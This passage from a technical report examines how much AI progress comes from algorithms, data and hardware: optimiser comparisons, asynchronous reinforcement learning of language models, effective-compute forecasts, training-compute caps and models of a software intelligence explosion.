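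Real training runs rarely separate these effects. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Sanderson and colleagues calculate an 11-fold efficiency gain from these GPU-hours but treat it as unreliable, because the GPUs differed and DeepSeek had made several other improvements. They prefer a 7-fold estimate from a test in which a Switch Transformer and a dense model did equal arithmetic per token.

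### Optimisers and batch size

An *optimiser* is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, a newer optimiser, calculates the change for each matrix of parameters as a whole.

Muon's gain is small compared with those above. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, in models from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured a speedup of about 10% in tokens at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH, which keeps the size of the parameter matrices fixed, achieved 20–30%, and this gain grew with longer training. MuonH also outperformed AdamW in a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers had chosen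 the settings for both runs by hand.

A model with a lower pretraining loss may not perform better after *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular purpose). *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on models of 30 to 600 million parameters, some of them trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. It reports that the gap between the optimisers after fine-tuning reverses as the amount of pretraining data grows. A developer who compares optimisers on short pretraining runs could therefore choose the wrong one for a long run.

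Batch size connects these comparisons to hardware. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon's advantage stayed the same or grew with larger batches. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD did very badly with batches above 128 sequences, but with batches of 64 it needed less than twice as much compute as AdamW. They cite a study that argues SGD works best with a batch of one sequence, and that the gap with AdamW would then be negligible.

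But a single short sequence is too little work to keep a modern GPU busy, and it can't be divided efficiently among thousands of chips. AdamW's FLOP advantage over SGD therefore depends partly on the large batches that parallel hardware requires. On a slow serial processor, a developer could use tiny batches with little loss of efficiency, and SGD would be much more competitive.

### How much of the progress came from data

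Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much of the recent improvement came from better text instead of better models. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from the one for OpenAI's GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, an open model from 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

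With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the model improvements 3.7. Patel and Han describe these gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores do not necessarily multiply as compute savings. The two gains multiply to 44, while the joint gain they report is a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separately measured gains greatly overstates the total, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

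The result does not contradict the claim that scale-dependent changes dominated earlier progress. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, when developers had already switched to Transformers, and uses the best balance between model size and data for every recipe. It therefore excludes both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, so their experiments could not measure gains from data.

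The gain from data may shrink at larger scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit from careful selection because they have little capacity, while large models can tolerate more low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps at low compute but that no filtering works best with enough compute. If that holds at the frontier, part of the factor of 12 would disappear there.

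Small tests may understate the value of some model improvements. Patel and Han argue that these improvements mainly made large training runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory. Stability and memory are seldom problems in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their experiment also left out synthetic text and new writing by human experts, and they call its scale extremely small.

Ho's newsletter post gives one reason to think data also matters at the frontier: capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that appear only when compute grows cannot easily explain that improvement, but changes made after pretraining could also have contributed to it.

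### Changing the compute without changing the chips

None of these studies ran the same pretraining methods, old and new, on two generations of chips. They vary the amount of compute, but not the balance between arithmetic, memory and communication.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 gives a rough idea of the combined effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the original 2019 training at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100s for $73, which is about 600 times cheaper. The article offers a guess at the breakdown: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware. Only the total comes from actual training costs, and nobody ran the old recipe on the new chips to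 check the breakdown.

Comparing LSTMs and Transformers by FLOP probably understates how much faster Transformers train on modern chips. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, an LSTM must process a text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process all its tokens at once during training. A chip that gains speed by doing more operations in parallel therefore helps the Transformer more. On an old serial processor, the Transformer would lose this advantage in time. It would also lose most of its advantage in FLOP, because such a machine could supply only a small amount of compute.

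## Reinforcement learning of language models

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further by having it attempt problems and learn from its scores. The model generates its own training data, which takes many passes through a large network, as in Go self-play. Generating answers and learning from them put very different demands on a chip. Several recent methods save time mainly by organising these two kinds of work better.

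### One round of training

The model generates several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number or running tests on code. If no program can check the answer, developers use a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The learning algorithm then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

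In most runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 maths problems per update, with 16 answers to each. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

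### Why chips stand idle

To generate one token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which an H100 needs at least 4.2 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.014 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of generation unless the chip works on many answers at once, so that each read of the weights produces many tokens. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate at which an H100 generated tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous answers, up to 128.

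The update works on finished answers and processes all their tokens at once, as in pretraining, so the chip's arithmetic speed sets the pace.

In *synchronous* training, the update waits until every answer in the batch is complete. Answers from reasoning models can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues give an illustration in which most answers take ten minutes but one takes two hours, while the other chips sit idle. The chip with the long answer is also inefficient, because it reads all the weights to write each token.

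Adding chips helps little, because each chip then has fewer answers to work on. Piché and colleagues note that doubling the number of GPUs, so that each handles 32 answers instead of 64, saves little time.

### Training without waiting

*Asynchronous* training lets some chips generate answers while others update the weights. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, AReaL, in which three quarters of the GPUs generate answers. When new weights arrive, these GPUs pause, load them, recompute the stored keys and values for their unfinished answers, and resume. A single answer can therefore come from several versions of the model. PipelineRL works similarly but saves time by keeping the old keys and values.

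Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with verl, an existing synchronous system, and with a synchronous version of AReaL. They ran both comparisons on Nvidia's H800, a variant of the H100.

| Parameters | GPUs | Task | verl, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | AReaL, hours | Speedup over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | maths | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3× |
| 7 billion | 192 | maths | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1× |
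| 14 billion | 256 | code | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0× |
| 32 billion | 384 | code | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5× |

The paper's headline 2.77-fold speedup compares AReaL with its own synchronous version, which is slower than verl. The verl times are estimates from measured throughput. Final scores were about the same with and without asynchronous training. The speedup falls as the models grow, but the task, the number of GPUs and the maximum allowed age of the answers also changed, so model size may not be the reason.

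PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per batch of answers. Piché and colleagues imitated the conventional system's learning with their own software and estimated its speed on 128 GPUs from smaller tests, rather than running it at full size.

According to a calculation in the same paper, with small batches, 44 GPUs that always have 192 answers each would write 92% as many tokens per second as 128 GPUs that run short of answers. The other 84 GPUs could then do the updates, and the whole system would run almost 1.6 times as fast. The advantage would shrink on a small cluster, where every GPU has plenty of answers anyway, and on a very large one, where the time to write a single long answer sets the limit. The speedup from asynchronous training therefore depends on the size of the cluster, even on one type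 of chip.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DORA* that some systems discard the longest answers, although these are often the most valuable for training. DORA keeps several versions of the model in use at once, so chips don't all have to wait to switch versions together.

### How old the answers can be

Asynchronous training is slightly off-policy, because an older version of the model wrote some of the data. Fu and colleagues varied how old that version could be when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and tested the model on AIME 2024, a maths competition.

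| Maximum age, training steps | Score, standard PPO | Score, adapted PPO | Tokens used per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 129,000 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 269,000 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 357,000 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 357,000 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 372,000 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 382,000 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 397,000 |

Standard PPO keeps the new model close to the version that wrote the answers, which holds it back if that version is old. The adapted PPO keeps it close to the version just before the update, which made training on answers up to eight steps old nearly harmless. But most of the speedup came from allowing answers to be just two steps old. The score of 23.3 is well below the scores for even older answers, so chance probably affected that run.

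Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight updates worked equally well with PipelineRL. In the original PipelineRL experiments, the early tokens of some long answers were almost 50 updates old, but by one statistical measure the data as a whole stayed about as close to the current model as in conventional training with eight updates per batch. Conventional training became unstable late in the run with 32 updates per batch and failed with 64. These limits can't be compared directly with Fu and colleagues' figures, because each of Fu and colleagues' training steps contains several updates.

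### Reaching a ceiling sooner or raising it

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 to study how results improve with longer training. Most of their tests used a model with 8 billion parameters. The first comparisons took about 4,000 GPU-hours each, later ones 16,000, and the longest run 100,000. They fitted the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out maths problems with the curve

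R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

A new method can improve the curve in three ways. If it only halves C_mid, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every scale. If it only raises B, the gain is (C ÷ C_mid)^(1 − B_old/B_new), which grows with compute. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of 1.77 with an older update formula, DAPO, and 2.01 with a newer one, CISPO. With the other constants equal, the gain would be 1.3 at ten times C_mid, and the newer formula would do slightly worse below C_mid. If a method raises A, the gain is infinite for scores above the old ceiling.

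Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. These are some of its fitted curves:

| Run | C_mid, GPU-hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| 2,048 answers per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 71.0% |

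Raising the limit on answer length or using larger batches lowers performance early in training but improves it later. If the first two runs both start at 35% (an assumed figure), their curves cross at roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who stopped at 16,000 would choose the shorter limit. Some published recipes also broke down as training continued. DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours in these tests because too many answers hit the length limit.

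Asynchronous training with PipelineRL mostly affected how soon the model approached its ceiling. CISPO raised the ceiling substantially when Khatri and colleagues added it to a basic recipe. But when they replaced CISPO with DAPO in the full ScaleRL recipe, the ceiling stayed the same within the margin of error of about 2 percentage points. So whether a change raises the ceiling depends on the other methods in use.

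Compute (C) is measured in GPU-hours, so these curves describe a method's performance on a GB200. PipelineRL's advantage comes partly from less idle time, which a FLOP count would not capture, and it could be larger or smaller on another chip.

### How reliable the curve is

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score leveled off near that value by 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a seemingly impossible ceiling of 100%.

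*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most developers. It also tests a simpler law, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both laws fitted its data almost perfectly. In maths, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but in coding and planning they varied more.

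Khatri and colleagues also mostly checked their predictions at twice the compute used to fit them, and at nearly three times for Scout. These checks are enough to choose between recipes for the next run, but they are weak evidence about a run a hundred times larger, where one law predicts a ceiling and the other predicts steady improvement until the score reaches 100%.

### Two programs, two probabilities

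Developers use one program to generate answers and another to train the model, because each has to be fast at a different job. The two programs add and round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. The training update uses the ratio of these probabilities to measure how much the model has changed since it generated the answer, so rounding differences can be mistaken for changes in the model.

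Softmax calculates a token's probability from a score, which BF16 can only represent in steps of 0.125 when it lies between 16 and 32. If the two programs round the score to neighbouring values, their probabilities for a rare token differ by about 13%. Khatri and colleagues' version of DAPO stops reinforcing a token once the ratio exceeds 1.26, so this error alone is half of the allowed 26% increase.

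Calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers reduces the problem. In Khatri and colleagues' basic recipe, this raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the full recipe, but it still helped Scout.

### What newer chips would change

None of these studies compared an old and a new method on two generations of chips. Fu and colleagues used H800s, Piché and colleagues used H100s, and Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, each with different models or training data. The effects of newer hardware described below are inferences from specifications.

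Rubin has 6.6 times the memory bandwidth of the H100 but only 4 times its BF16 arithmetic speed, so writing answers should speed up more than updating the model. If synchronous training takes 60 minutes to write answers and 40 to update the model on H100s, those steps could take about 9 and 10 minutes on Rubin. Because writing would take a smaller share of the time, asynchronous training would eliminate less waiting. By the roofline model, Rubin also needs fewer simultaneous answers than the H100 to reach full speed in BF16, but in FP8 it needs about 400, compared with the H100's 295, which would make it harder to keep the chips busy. A laboratory that replaced its H100s with a smaller number of Rubins would have more answers per chip and less need for asynchronous training in either format.

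Larger memory lets a chip work on more answers at once, because it must store separate keys and values for each unfinished answer. Suppose these take 1 gigabyte per answer and the weights take 15. A chip with 80 gigabytes has room for 65 answers, and one with 160 has room for 145, so doubling the memory more than doubles the number of answers. Very long answers would still be slow to write, because the chip must read each answer's keys and values separately, however many it handles.

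Faster links would probably save little time when sending new weights to the GPUs that generate text. At the full speed of Fu and colleagues' network, copying a 32-billion-parameter model would take 0.16 seconds, while each training step took about half an hour. Link speed matters more when a single model is spread over many chips.

Low-precision generation could bring a larger speedup. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the time to read them, but it widens the gap between the two programs' probabilities. Piché and colleagues list low precision and old weights among the reasons why the model generating answers can differ from the model being trained. Developers correct for both with the same probability ratio. Methods that still work with old answers may therefore become more valuable on chips with fast low-precision formats, even if those chips spend less time idle.

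### A tenfold gain that needs longer answers

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the overall value of reasoning training by asking how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model. On three tests of science and maths, it would have needed on the order of ten times as much. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

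Reinforcement learning can take much less compute than pretraining. Khatri and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But reasoning models write much more text before they answer, and the tenfold figure excludes the compute this takes. Ho and Berg suggest that only about half of the benefit comes from the training itself.

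More pretraining would also increase the compute needed per answer, though by less than longer reasoning does. If model size and data grow equally, ten times the pretraining compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much arithmetic. A reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens takes ten times as much arithmetic per answer. Whether the compute it saves in training outweighs the extra compute per answer depends on how many questions people ask it.

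### Larger base models

The tenfold estimate applies to models of one period and does not show whether the gain grows with compute. The best evidence that it might grow comes from Scout, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a higher ceiling. But Scout differed in pretraining and design, so it may simply have been a better model that started with a higher score. The one-sixth also excludes the compute used to pretrain Scout.

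Fu and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern when measured by improvement, with the smaller models gaining more. In maths, their 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 12.9 points and the 7-billion-parameter model 8.8. In coding, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.7 and the 32-billion-parameter model 3.6. However, the larger models started with higher scores, which left less room to improve, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained for fewer steps than the 14-billion one, so these figures cannot settle the question either.

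There is good reason to expect some dependence on scale because, as Forethought argues, a model must sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning can strengthen its successes. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, and nearly all the computation on that problem is wasted. A larger base model could learn from more of the hard problems. It would also waste more attempts on easy ones, since it learns nothing when all 16 answers are correct. Developers would therefore need harder problems as their models improved.

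A convincing test would start with several base models that differ only in pretraining compute. Researchers would give each the same reinforcement learning, then measure how many times more pretraining compute a copy without reinforcement learning would need to reach the same score. If that factor rose from the smallest base model to the largest, with reinforcement learning compute included and answer length held equal, the gain would depend on scale. Forethought points out that the test should also use tasks unlike those in training, because much of the value of reinforcement learning probably comes from performance on such tasks, and that nobody has proposed a clear way to measure this.

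## What forecasts of AI progress assume about algorithmic gains

Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms in one number, *effective compute*. They multiply the physical compute in a training run by the efficiency of its methods relative to a reference algorithm. If the largest runs use four times as much compute as a year ago, and new methods need a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. This arithmetic describes the past year, but using it to forecast assumes that the threefold gain would have arrived even if compute had not grown.

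### From AlexNet to effective compute

The practice goes back to an OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer FLOP, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many FLOP per pass. Moore's law, at its original rate, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

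The 44-fold gain depends on details of the test. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The figure also counts only floating-point operations. EfficientNet relies on depthwise convolutions, which reduce GPU time much less than they reduce arithmetic, so GPU-hours may have fallen by a smaller factor.

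Rates varied across other comparisons. The FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image network, fell tenfold in four years, almost the same pace as for AlexNet. In translation, the FLOP needed fell 61-fold in three years. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go a year later with one-eighth of the compute. OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, with a fifth of the original compute after two months of improvements. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing the two game results with the longer trends, because each came mostly from one research group over a short time.

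"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This figure multiplies a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs by a 25-fold improvement in the efficiency of reaching AlexNet's level of performance. The paper describes this calculation as more speculative than the rest of its analysis.

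Hernandez and Brown define effective compute in terms of how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the results of 2018. But their factor of 25 measures how much less compute the methods of 2018 needed to reach the results of 2012. Christiano's chess comparison suggests that these two directions of a cross-era test can give very different results. Hernandez and Brown recognised this problem and thought 25 was probably too low. They guessed that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well.

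### What current estimates hold fixed

In his newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Including error ranges, the estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Simple comparisons between models can produce absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold a year.

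*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a more careful method. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the improvement from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. On average, k is 0.168, and b rises by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

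Small errors in k change this result considerably. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 gives 4.4-fold progress and a k of 0.12 gives 12-fold. The paper's full range is 1 to 50, depending on the Llama generation. The paper also assumes the same k for old and new methods, which makes the saving equal at 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studies the cost of using models rather than training them. It tracks the price of running a benchmark at a fixed score between April 2024 and November 2025. It focuses on open-weight models, which any company can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers estimate an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year,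 with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The hardware adjustment divides by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% annual fall in cost. But the cited source is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would make the divisor 1.3 and the algorithmic gain 3.5. The adjustment also uses a single hardware trend, but generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. If the cost of bandwidth falls faster than that average trend, the calculation counts the difference as algorithmic progress.

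The choice of models matters more. The 3.2 figure uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including all open-weight models lowers it to 0.85, which would mean no progress, although the interval extends to 1.7. Progress also varies with the score. Before any hardware adjustment, and with closed models included, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

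| Estimate | Result held fixed | Resource counted | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | training FLOP | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | loss on standard texts | training FLOP | 2.7× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined benchmark score | training FLOP | 6× (1–50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | GPQA Diamond score | price of running the model, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) |

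The figures in the second and fourth rows are close, but they measure different things. A developer can train a small model for longer to make it as good as a larger one. The small model is cheaper to run than the larger one, but the longer training uses more compute, so the change counts as progress in the fourth row and could count as a loss in the second.

*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so distillation can make an existing capability much cheaper without helping a developer reach a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, while the prices in *The Price of Progress* include their effect.

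### Gains that come from growing compute

In a hypothetical example, the gain over a reference algorithm grows as C^(1/6), where C is the compute of the largest training run. If C grows fourfold a year, measured efficiency rises by a factor of 4^(1/6), or 1.26, each year without any new inventions. If a forecaster observes efficiency tripling each year, dividing out the effect of growing compute leaves a yearly factor of 3 ÷ 1.26, or 2.38. The table shows the next five years if new inventions continue at this pace.

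| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly algorithmic gain | Algorithmic gain after five years | Growth in effective compute | Forecast with a constant 3× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.00× | 243× | 249,000× | 249,000× |
| 2× | 2.67× | 136× | 4,400× | 7,800× |
| none | 2.38× | 77× | 77× | 243× |

If compute keeps growing fourfold, the usual method of multiplying compute growth by algorithmic gains gives the right total, even though it overstates the contribution of new inventions. The total becomes wrong if compute grows more slowly than it did while the forecaster was measuring the trend. If compute stops growing, assuming a constant rate of algorithmic gains overstates progress by a factor of about three after five years.

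The difference may be larger for pretraining. Forethought derives doubling times from the pretraining experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. These correspond to a yearly gain of 3.3-fold when compute grows and 1.9-fold when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over five years, the gains compound to about 380-fold and 25-fold. Both rates are quite uncertain because they depend on the long extrapolation of the LSTM curve.

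### Whether algorithms would keep improving at fixed compute

The rate of algorithmic gains at fixed compute matters most for a *software intelligence explosion*. In this scenario, AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the resulting systems make further improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers.

In their pretraining study, Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A method whose gain grows with scale stops becoming more valuable when training runs stop growing. Researchers who rely on small tests may also miss such methods. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory therefore needs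 large experiments to find out which methods work at large scale.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. If gains do not depend on scale, the same improvements are available to researchers however large their training runs are. If they do, more compute makes new improvements available. It also makes them easier to notice, since a large gain shows up even in a clumsy implementation.

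The argument for lower odds is that some past progress came from growing compute, so progress at fixed compute was slower than usually estimated. If the future resembles the past, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would also make slower progress.

The argument for higher odds is that the methods that became useful at one level of compute may be a poor guide to how many will become useful at the next. If training runs reached 10³² FLOP before an explosion began, the explosion might draw on many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought suspects that larger scales offer more room for improvement. It notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. Organising 10,000 people well probably also brings larger gains than organising ten.

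The argument for lower odds of an intelligence explosion has better evidence, although the measurements behind it cover small models. The argument for higher odds relies on analogies, and a new source of algorithmic gains might turn out to offer very little. Uncertainty about the next source is a good reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but it raises the probability of an explosion mainly for forecasters who had considered one very unlikely.

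Ho reaches a similar view in his post. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the subject, but does not rule it out. He gives roughly a 15% chance to software progress of five orders of magnitude in one year. AI systems doing research might find methods that scale far better than today's, or a great many improvements that work at any scale. Ho thinks both would be hard, since human researchers have not done either. Improving data could be easier, because the evidence that gains depend on scale comes mostly from changes to models and training recipes.

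### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also says that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At this rate, after five years a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The proposal therefore calls for restricting algorithmic research as well, though it acknowledges that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

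If most gains depend on growing compute, a cap would hold back capabilities for longer, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. In the invented example, progress at fixed compute is 2.38-fold a year, so after five years a run at the cap would be equivalent to 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about a third as much but still 77 times the cap. That degree of scale dependence would delay the problem by about a year and a quarter.

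A cap would be less effective against gains that do not need large runs. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from better data appeared at 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the proposed limit. Distillation could also weaken a cap that counts only the compute used to train the small model. A developer could use the outputs of a large model trained before the agreement to train a better model within the limit.

Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because good methods become easier to find as compute grows. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute. Even if all research stopped, existing methods would also become ten times more efficient over that growth in compute, by the C^(1/6) rule.

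### Two conditions for a software explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates whether AI research could accelerate with a fixed number of chips and researchers. It separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Compute here means inference compute, which is used to run trained models rather than to train them.

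Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster but must still wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks but can't do more work in total.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

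He estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, equivalent to continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86. The ratio of the continuous rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that the next doubling requires. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, based on how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown.

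Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from his ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about the efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, while his other five inputs together account for 24%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

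The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress*, a continuous rate of 1.17. The other half is divided equally among an estimate for image recognition (0.92), Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining (0.99) and an estimate for the scale-independent changes in Gundlach and colleagues' pretraining study (0.09).

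The last figure probably understates progress at fixed compute, because it completely excludes scale-dependent methods, which save some compute even when runs stay the same size. Forethought's 155-fold gain over eight years at 10¹⁸ FLOP corresponds to a rate of 0.63. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how the efficiency returns change with different choices.

| Calculation | Efficiency returns |
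|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* alone | 1.36 |
| Tadepalli's average, with 0.63 in place of 0.09 | 1.17 |
| Tadepalli's average | 1.07 |
| Tadepalli's average, with experiment compute included in research effort | 0.80 |
| Scale-independent pretraining changes alone | 0.10 |

Each row depends on data from years when compute was growing. *The Price of Progress* lets training compute vary. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Some of the measured gain in inference efficiency may therefore have come from larger training runs, which could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips.

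Tadepalli says his model does not describe bottlenecks from training or experiments. He suggests that policy should focus on slowing efficiency before capability. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. But a regulator would find it hard to aim for 6% when the estimate could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

### Whether more researchers can replace more compute

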